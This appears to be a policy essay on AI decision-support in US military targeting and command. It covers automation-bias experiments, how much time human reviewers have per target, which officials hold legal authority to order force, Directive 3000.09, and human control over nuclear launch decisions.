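Officials told Bloomberg that, before the strike on the school at Minab, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If those staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they showed automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The bias can lead people to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission), as may have happened at Minab, or to follow wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary evidence (an error of commission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favor of their own judgment even when the machine has been more accurate.

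People have died both when operators relied too much on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that established practice favored the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Putting a person between the software and the weapon can therefore prevent some mistakes and introduce others.

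### Experiments with good and bad advice

Most research on automation bias has used fairly small American samples, but Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, for a study published in 2024. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they each judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

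Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of beginners. But the peak is only five percentage points above the rate for the least experienced group. The curve also measures only how much people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to do so, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

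In a follow-up study in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, which is a good reason to trust it.

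The study reports algorithm aversion of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, which would mean that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Those figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it, and the analysis covers 516.

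*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting aid that is in real use. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but less when they also saw an explanation of the recommendation. Reducing this aversion helps only if the recommendations are right. People may also be more skeptical in an experiment than after reviewing hundreds of targets in a shift.

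Two other experiments found the opposite problem. In the simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then received feedback from a robot. The feedback was in fact random, and it cut their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change a judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice might more often spare a threat than kill a civilian.

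That reluctance only helps someone who has already formed a judgment. In both the aircraft test and the robot simulations, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who opens a proposed target in Maven may see the target's label first, and at Minab the label was wrong. These experiments may therefore understate how often people go along with a machine in a real headquarters.

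Senior officers' stated views on when to trust AI look sensible. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each rated their trust in nine versions of an imaginary AI technology in a war against a major power. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise versions and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

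The survey told officers how precise each version was, but users of real tools may not have that information. The cadets' habit of trusting a well-tested adviser is useful only if the adviser has been tested. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reported that one AI company official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using the model.

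Better software may also make people check its output less. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### What it takes to refuse

A reviewer needs a reason to refuse a target. At Minab, a reviewer would have needed the date of the last image, the date an analyst last confirmed the site, and a current picture. A screen that shows only a target's type, priority and proposed weapon lets the reviewer judge little more than whether the entry looks plausible. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors often look plausible.

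*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a simulated crisis, or running the same prompt again, changed language models' decisions. A planner who sees one recommendation from such a model cannot tell whether a second run would have reversed it. In an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people still had to check the results for realism, according to *Small Wars Journal* (2026).

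Officers of the XVIII Airborne Corps hoped that AI would let them process 5,000 targets a day. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 833 hours a day, the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. A second review of every target would double that to about 208 people.

Much of the software's appeal, however, is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Emelia Probasco, who found that 20 people using Maven in the same corps performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The table shows how much time a reviewer would have per target on an eight-hour shift with no other work.

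| Targets a day | Reviewers | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 960 | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 104 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| 5,000 | 10 | 58 seconds |

In the last two rows a person still approves every target, but the approval would be nominal because reviewers would have time to read an entry and almost none to look for a reason to reject it. A spokesman could still truthfully say that humans made all the decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

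The problem gets worse when refusing a target takes longer than approving it. Suppose approval takes one minute, and refusal takes 20 minutes more because the reviewer has to call an analyst and write an explanation. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes a day. Reviewing 5,000 targets takes 5,000 minutes, which leaves enough time for 230 refusals. If 500 of the targets are wrong, at least 270 of those will be approved even if the reviewers recognize every error. A commander could fix this by holding any target a reviewer doubts and having someone else write the explanation later.

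A smaller staff can also sort the targets by risk to civilians. If the same 20 people spent one minute on each of 4,500 routine targets, they could spend about ten minutes on each of the 500 riskiest. This is probably the best use of their time, but the sorting depends on the records. The Minab school's label was outdated, so it could easily have been sorted as routine.

Longer reviews of machine recommendations would not fix a bad standard for accepting them. Israel's Lavender system identified about 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. Israeli military sources claimed about 90% accuracy, but *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* points out that nobody has validated the figure or specified what it is a percentage of. If it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve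 each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was the choice of those levels, made before anyone reviewed a name.

### Whether saved time goes to thinking or to acting

VanHerck argued that faster warning and staff work create "decision space" by giving leaders longer to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar hope for individual users, who "in a perfect world" would leave technical details to the software and spend more time on larger questions, such as compliance with the laws of war. The opposing claim is that leaders will use the saved time to act sooner, because each side fears that the other will.

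A simple formula shows where the two claims differ:

$$D = W - S - E$$

The time leaders have to decide is the time between the warning and the expected attack, minus the time the staff needs to prepare options and the time forces need to carry out an order. Suppose the warning comes 72 hours before the expected attack, the staff needs 48 hours and forces need 12. Leaders then have 12 hours to decide. If software cuts the staff work to 6 hours, they have 54. But if the adversary also learns to prepare its attack 42 hours faster, the warning comes only 30 hours ahead and leaders are back to 12.

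The first claim is therefore true if the adversary's timetable does not change and leaders use the extra hours. They are more likely to do so when their forces could survive a first strike, because waiting is then less dangerous. The second claim is true if striking first brings a large advantage and each side believes the other might do so. It can be true even if the adversary is not faster, as long as leaders think it could be.

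Past crises provide an example of each. In October 1962 American analysts found Soviet missiles in photographs of Cuba within about a day. President Kennedy heard on October 16 and announced a naval blockade on October 22, after some advisers had initially favored an air strike. He had those days partly because the analysis was fast and partly because Moscow did not know that he had found the missiles. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilize. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, and Germany sent a 12-hour ultimatum the next day and declared war on August 1. Historians disagree about how much the timetables influenced that decision, but the timetables clearly made waiting more dangerous for Germany.

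More recent evidence suggests that organizations use saved time to do more. Maven sped up work on the target lists for the attack on Iran, but officials said the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalize them. Washington chose the date of that attack, so this does not show that mutual fear drove the hurry. Crews in the Air Force's MASH experiment also used the time they saved to do more tasks, as the organizers wanted.

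A third possibility is that faster analysis slows decisions. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which determines how much each outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but an organization still has to agree on the judgment. A headquarters with ten options instead of three has more to argue about, and in a crisis the argument would use up some of the hours the software had saved.

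Officials have described the staff hours that GIDE's tools save, but have not published how long leaders then took to decide. A future round could measure both by recording when the options reached the commander and when the commander chose one. The opposing team would need to be able to attack early, or the commander would have no reason to hurry.

### Which human is in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that a system cannot proceed until a person approves. A person "on the loop" supervises the system and can step in. Officials do not always follow this distinction, and they often don't say who the person is or what that person sees.

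| Where officials use the idea | Which person | At what step | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIDE 6, 2023 | Not specified | Decisions in "globally integrated operations" | "More data-informed", without details |
| Agent Network, 2026 | Commanders | Targeting and strike decisions | Options and a picture of the battlefield |
| Army Cyber Command, 2026 | A team working with the agents | Daily checks of the agents' work | The work the agents have done |

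The CDAO release on GIDE 6 quoted Martell promising faster human-in-the-loop decisions. In planning across commands, that human could be an officer who accepts an option for the list, a member of the Joint Staff who compares the options, or the Secretary, who chooses one.

Stanley promised that the Agent Network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to the Potomac Officers Club. That promise names the decision it covers. But *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes the network's output as new target options, and an agent that proposes a target has already done part of the targeting. If options arrive in seconds and the commander has to answer almost as quickly, human judgment will consist largely of accepting or rejecting the agent's work.

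Army Cyber Command uses "human in the loop" more loosely. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quoted the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that all the agents' work is "safeguarded with a human in the loop". He also said each machine team checks in daily with a human team, which corrects and retrains the agents. If the agents act between those checks, the humans supervise them rather than approve each step. That may be acceptable for routine network maintenance, where people can often reverse a mistake the next day, but not for a missile strike.

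Schwarz, whom Lushenko quotes, sets a stricter standard, under which the user should have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, proper training, and the opportunity to intervene in time. The reviewer with 58 seconds would probably lack both adequate information and the opportunity to intervene in time. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not settle the matter because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In April 2026 Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised the Pentagon's testers for their work on "how to evaluate" workflows that use AI, which suggests that the methods were still developing.

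Better records would help show whether human review works. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer to document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. For targeting, the software could also record which evidence a reviewer opened, how long the review took and how many targets the reviewer refused. If reviewers approved 99.9% of targets after 20 seconds each, the software could be excellent or the reviewers careless. A unit could find out by adding practice targets it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as airport security does with images of fake weapons. The practice targets would have to stay out of any system that can send a task to a real weapon.

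## Who may order the use of force, and where the software enters

An officer who approves a target in Maven can do so only because someone higher up has authorized the operation and set its limits. US law and standing orders assign each kind of decision to use force to a level of command, from the captain of a ship under attack up to the President. Software can enter those decisions in three ways:

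- It can make the decision, so that force follows unless a person steps in.
- It can supply inputs, such as an identification or a list of options, to a person who decides.
- It can change who holds the authority, for example when its estimate of civilian deaths determines whether a strike needs the Secretary's approval.

| Decision | Who may make it | Main legal source | Software that feeds it |
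|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | The commander on the spot | Standing rules of engagement | Shared tracks, automatic defenses |
| Strikes in an approved operation | A combatant commander, or a subordinate to whom the commander delegates | US Code, title 10, section 164; the operation's own rules of engagement | Maven, Joint Fires Network, Agent Network |
| A new operation, or a transfer of forces between commands | The Secretary, under the President | Title 10, sections 113 and 162 | Tools for global integration |
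| The start of hostilities | The President, with Congress | The Constitution; War Powers Resolution | Warning and option tools, through the staff; their influence is not public |
| Nuclear use | The President alone | The President's role as commander in chief | A separate nuclear command system |

### Self-defense

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued the standing rules of engagement, which are partly classified, in 2005. They apply to US forces unless superiors change them for an operation. They give every unit commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and commanders at any level may judge it from the facts they have, without permission from above.

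Some weapons at this level can already fire without a person ordering each shot. Since 1980 Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to that mode. A missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so the crew decides whether to turn that mode on, and the gun does the rest.

CJADC2 mainly gives a captain more information, through a shared picture that identifies approaching objects. Captains have misjudged such objects before. In 1987 the crew of the frigate Stark tracked an Iraqi jet without treating it as a threat, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later the Vincennes shot down an airliner. A correct label from another sensor might have helped the Stark, although the Vincennes crew had one and rejected it. A captain with seconds to decide may also accept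 whatever label is on the screen. In that case a distant analyst or algorithm in effect judges the object's intent, while the captain keeps the legal authority.

### Strikes within an approved operation

Section 161 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, lets the President create a combatant command. Section 164 makes its commander responsible to the President and the Secretary for the missions they assign, and gives the commander authority over all aspects of operations by the assigned forces. This authority depends on the assigned mission and does not let a commander start a war.

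The number of commands may grow. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to plan a combatant command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The President could create it under section 161 and would have to notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The command is still a concept, and officials have not decided whether it would direct strikes itself or only supply forces to the regional commands.

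Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. The legal question is then whether a particular person or building belongs to that force. Maven's labels help people make that judgment, which was wrong at Minab.

Combatant commanders can, and often do, delegate strike approval within limits that the Secretary sets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

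Under a rule like this, the casualty estimate determines who must approve a strike. Suppose software predicts 24 deaths because its records show 24 residents in a building where 40 people now live. A commander can approve the strike, and the Secretary never sees it. The software has not recommended anything, but its error has moved the decision from the Secretary to a commander. At Minab, an estimate based on the outdated record would have counted no pupils.

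A higher volume of targets can also move the authority to approve strikes down the chain of command. Suppose a Secretary has two hours a day for strike approvals and each takes ten minutes, which allows 12 a day. The Secretary could review 12% of targets at 100 a day, but only 1.2% at 1,000 a day. To keep the faster pace, the Secretary would have to delegate strikes that would once have come to the Pentagon, even though nobody has judged them less serious.

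### The Secretary's orders

Under Section 162, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary to the combatant commander, unless the President changes it. Under the same section, only the Secretary may authorize moving forces from one combatant command to another, following procedures the President has approved. A request for another region's aircraft carrier therefore goes to the Secretary.

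Congress barred the Chairman from exercising command over any forces, but shared data may make the Chairman's Joint Staff more powerful in practice. Commanders used to know far more about their theaters than anyone in Washington. If the Joint Staff sees the same data on ships and stocks, it can challenge a commander's request in detail, and the Secretary can more easily refuse it.

Authority can therefore also move up. President Johnson and his advisers chose many bombing targets in North Vietnam over Tuesday lunches, working from lists and maps. A President today could watch a live display and pick targets one by one. That would tighten political control but not necessarily improve it, because the President would know less about each target than the analysts do.

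### The President and Congress

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to regain some of its influence. The resolution sets these duties:

- The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
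- The President must report to Congress within 48 hours, giving the legal authority for the action and its estimated scope and duration.
- The President must end the use of force within 60 days of the date the report was due, or of its submission if earlier, unless Congress authorizes it. Another 30 days are available if troops need them to withdraw safely.

Presidents of both parties have questioned whether the War Powers Resolution is constitutional, and it has rarely stopped a war. Sending combat forces into a foreign country's waters or airspace can also require a report, but it starts the 60-day clock only if hostilities are under way or imminent. Many of the deterrence options that GIDE's tools help build can therefore go ahead without a vote in Congress.

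Software affects the resolution because the law limits how long forces fight, but not how much they destroy. The Pentagon reached its total of 13,000 targets in Iran more than three weeks before the limit would have applied. If targeting software lets the military strike more targets in a day, more of the war will already be finished when Congress reaches the deadline.

The resolution also leaves a gap by not defining "hostilities." In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya beyond 60 days, arguing that they were not "hostilities" in the law's sense, partly because US forces faced little risk. A later administration could make the same argument for a campaign fought mostly with drones. The argument would be weaker if the drones killed many people or the enemy could strike back elsewhere.

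The resolution does not require the President to tell Congress which options the staff dropped or what part software played. Congress can ask, and it controls the money. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether or how to legislate in response to possible renewed action against Iran. Democrats, who had won both chambers, promised intense oversight of the Pentagon in the next Congress.

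### Software that manages authorities

According to GAO's summary, the October 2024 CJADC2 requirements call for systems that "manage authorities such as rules of engagement". Software comes closest to the legal structure here, and the phrase could describe at least four designs.

| Design | What the software does | Whose judgment it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Shows which unit holds which permission | The person who reads it |
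| Gate | Blocks a task when the unit lacks permission | The person who wrote the rule |
| Trigger | Turns a permission on when a set event occurs | The person who wrote the rule, and then the software that detects the event |
| Transfer | Moves a permission to another commander when conditions change | The person who set the conditions, and the software that judges whether they hold |

A ledger informs officers' decisions, and a correct one would strengthen control by showing them at once whether a strike needed higher approval. A gate goes further and enforces the limits that leaders set. It would need an exception for self-defense, because the standing rules do not let anyone take that right from a unit commander.

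Both designs can fail when a unit loses its connection. If the Secretary withdraws a permission while jamming has cut a unit off, the unit's copy of the ledger will still show the permission, and its gate would let the strike through. Engineers could give each permission an expiry time, so that a unit that had heard nothing for six hours, say, would lose it. But an enemy could then take away a unit's authority to attack by jamming its radio.

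A trigger changes who holds the authority. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy foresaw "event-driven" authorities of this kind. Suppose a superior rules that a destroyer may strike a missile site if the site launches a missile. The superior's decision is lawful, and a person has made it. But whether the destroyer may fire on a given day depends on the detection software. If the software checks every hour and wrongly reports a launch once in 10,000 checks, the chance of at least one false permission over 30 days is

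1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁷²⁰ ≈ 7%.

If ten such rules cover ten sites and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error rises to about 51%. A person who approves each rule separately might reasonably accept a 7% risk but would probably hesitate at 51%. The destroyer's captain can still check whether a launch happened, so the design is much safer if the permission allows a strike than if it orders one.

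Advance delegation is much older than software. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the President. An officer would have judged whether that condition had been met, and could have hesitated. A program that evaluates the condition does not pause unless its designers include a step for a person to confirm the event.

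A transfer would suit operations in which the lead for strikes shifts, as the services practiced at Valiant Shield in 2024. But if the software wrongly marked a headquarters as lost, two commanders could believe they held the same authority, or the wrong commander could act on it. Officials do not appear to have said which of the four designs they are building.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

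The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deputy Secretary Hicks approved the present version in January 2023. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

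The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require manual control, so a person may judge the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and let it operate alone.

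Three top officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must also approve them before forces use them (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". The directive exempts some defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under a crew's supervision.

Decision-support software falls outside most of the directive because it does not fire weapons. If Maven recommends a building and an officer selects it, the building counts as a target selected by an operator, and the directive does not address why the officer selected it. Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to operators and ranking them. The directive covers a drone that does these things for its own missile, but apparently not headquarters software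 that does them for the whole theater.

An example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how little a human's choice of target may decide. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks, but the formation breaks up before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If decision-support software had proposed the formation as a target, software would have acted both before and after the only human choice. The article also says it is unclear where AI agents that plan and propose courses of action would fit in the definitions.

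People who authorize a strike remain bound by the law of war whatever decision-support software they use. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* that those who authorize, direct or operate weapons covered by the directive must also follow the rules of engagement. These duties apply to the people involved and do not require anyone to review the software before use.

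CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system. That would bring senior review to the tools with the most influence on strikes. Deciding which software counts would be difficult because the same platform also processes troop records and fuel data, and its makers update it constantly. A narrower rule could cover only functions that nominate or rank targets or assign weapons to them. It would still cover Maven's part in the Iran campaign, but supply reports would not need approval from three senior officials.

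Several rules changed or came under review in 2025 and 2026:

- The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive, with an unclassified explanation.
- The same act requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues report that the framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028.
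- In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and to review it every year.

The assessments are the measure most likely to apply to decision-support software. They cover systems with at least 500 users a year, which includes Maven, but could leave out a planning or targeting tool with a few hundred specially approved users. Congress also set no minimum performance standard.

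The deadline for the new directive fell on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version. It must brief Congress on any change, so the committees may know more. They will also decide how much to write into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step toward legislation in July. The House draft for fiscal year 2027 would require procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end the use of force. It covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, which could extend the rule to decision-support software. The Senate draft has a more detailed policy on autonomous weapons. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits in the final act,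 which was still unfinished in mid-November.

The Pentagon's orders favor speed. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a Barrier Removal Board that may waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board's power is worded broadly enough to cover it, because the directive is not a statute. Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The law and the chain of command, rather than the company, would then set the limits on a model's use.

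### Nuclear weapons and the separate command system

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. No statute requires the Secretary, the Chairman or Congress to agree. The President would normally confer with advisers over a secure line, choose from prepared options and prove his identity with a code. The Pentagon's command center would then send a coded order to the crews, who verify it and launch.

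Officers may refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2017 that he would tell a President if an order was illegal and would then help find legal options. His answer shows that the staff's influence lies in the list of options, since even an officer who refuses an order goes back to it.

GAO describes the nuclear command and control system as a large, complex set of components in several domains that keeps the President connected to the forces in a nuclear event. It includes warning satellites, ground radars, command aircraft and hardened communications. STRATCOM has overseen it as a whole since 2018. Its builders put survival and authentication first, so that the President can always reach the forces and nobody else can give a valid order. CJADC2 aims for speed and wide sharing, which would be dangerous priorities for a launch order.

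Nuclear command and CJADC2 are nonetheless connected. Hyten, by then Vice Chairman, said in 2020 that they were intertwined because nuclear command would operate in elements of JADC2. GAO lists the nuclear system among command efforts that could contribute to CJADC2, but found the extent of its contribution unclear. The CDAO's web page on CJADC2 describes capabilities that span the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Public descriptions of Global Data Integration, STRATCOM's data service for other commands, don't show whether nuclear data pass through it.

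The software's most direct link to nuclear decisions may not depend on shared computers. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If commanders use the Joint Fires Network to match weapons to DF-26 launchers and strike them in a conventional war, Chinese leaders could see the strikes as an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. American satellites that carry nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, so an enemy attack on them could similarly alarm Washington. A commander in the Pacific could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war by approving an ordinary strike, which is a good reason to require higher-level approval for such targets.

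General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until late 2025, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decisions but must never make them. In the same speech he described work on AI-enabled, human-led tools to help leaders respond in complex, time-sensitive situations. In a written statement to Congress in 2025, he promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. These statements rule out an automatic launch but accept AI in the analysis that comes before a launch decision.

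### Human control from the warning to the launch

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. Suppose, with invented figures, that warning crews need four minutes to assess a launch, the staff needs six to connect and brief the President, and the missile crews need five to carry out an order. The President then has 15 minutes to decide. Software that halved the time for assessment and briefing would add five minutes, which would help a President who may have just woken up.

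But the assessment is also where a machine's mistake could do the most harm. The US looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect the missile in flight. In November 1979, data from a training scenario got into NORAD's live computers and showed a mass Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. If an AI model had merged both feeds into one assessment and made the error itself, the two sources would have seemed to agree. Engineers can avoid this by using AI on each feed separately and keeping the raw data on display.

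Governments have made several commitments to human control. They differ in how far back from the launch they reach.

| Commitment | Legal force | Reaches the launch | Reaches warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy, which a later President can change | Yes | Yes, for actions "critical to informing" the President's decision |
| Framework published with the October 2024 national security memorandum | Policy, apparently rescinded in June 2026 | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words |
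| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political promise | Yes | No |
| Fiscal year 2025 authorization act, section 1638 | Law, but a statement of policy without penalties | Yes | Not clearly |

On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's agreement matters because it had long avoided nuclear commitments with Washington. But the statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could comply while relying on AI to detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a reply. Neither government can check the other's compliance.

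Congress adopted a similar position the next month, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted when the bill appeared. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This protects the human steps that carry out a President's decision. The wording leaves the decision to the President and does not regulate how the President reaches it. The section also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities", so AI should not weaken the checks that show an order is genuine.

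Congress saw opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks and make planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping the final authorization human. The text is narrower on early warning. It mentions the security of the networks, which could mean defending them against hackers, and neither allows nor forbids software to judge whether an attack is under way.

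Executive policy did address the judgment. The framework accompanying the White House (2024) memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing the President's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which on its face includes the framework, so Americans can no longer cite the 2024 rule as current policy. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. It orders a classified annex, which may contain an equivalent rule, and the Pentagon can keep a human involved in those actions even without one.

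Even under the wider wording, the human in the loop for "informing" the President could be an officer who reads out a machine's assessment with no time to examine it. An effective rule would have to state which judgments a person must make from the sensor data before anyone briefs the President. Congress could require this without limiting AI in maintenance, network security or peacetime planning.

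### Whether political control still holds

The argument that political control is intact rests on law and the record of the Iran war. No US statute gives software any authority. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a program cannot be part of it. The President's order to attack Iran passed through the Secretary to CENTCOM, as section 162 provides. A leader with live data can also control forces more closely than one who waits for briefing slides, and a gate in the software could enforce a limit that tired staff might overlook.

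This argument is strong for the decision to start a war. Washington chose the date, so the President did not have to accept a machine's first answer to meet an adversary's timetable, and political leaders set the pace of the preparations.

The same facts are much weaker evidence of control over how forces fight. The President's order named no targets, and his approval could not have caught the error at Minab. Presidents have always delegated such choices. Control depends on whether the people given that authority can use it. A lawful chain of command shows who is responsible for a strike, but not whether anyone understood the target.

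The opposing argument is that software can limit the Secretary's choice by filtering the options. A Secretary who receives three options from a general can ask why a fourth is missing, and the general can usually explain. If software removed the fourth from a set of hundreds, the general may not know it existed. The Secretary still makes the choice, but nobody in the room can explain why the options were limited to those three. A faster pace adds to the problem by giving leaders more reason to delegate.

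Part of this argument applies to any staff, since generals have at times presented a President with one plan they favored and two they knew the President would reject. Software that kept the discarded options on file would improve on that. The argument from options therefore succeeds only if the software's filtering is harder to question than a staff officer's, which depends on what the software records and whom leaders can ask.

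The argument from pace is strongest when the attacker sets the deadline. In self-defense, seconds count and the law already lets a captain act alone. In a missile attack, the flight time limits how long the President has to decide. Even then, the President could wait to see whether the warning was true and still retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike, although the United States might lose its land-based missiles. For most other uses of force, a leader can ask for another day, though the delay may give up surprise or let a target move away.

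Control therefore looks weakest in the middle of the ladder, in a large campaign that leaders have already approved. Thousands of individually lawful strikes can add up to a wider war than anyone authorized, and each officer sees only a few of them. Leaders could require fresh approval when a campaign passes a set number of targets, reaches a new category of target such as missiles that may carry nuclear warheads, or kills more civilians than they expected. A ledger of authorities could track all three, provided the count of civilian deaths came from different records than those used to put the targets on the list.
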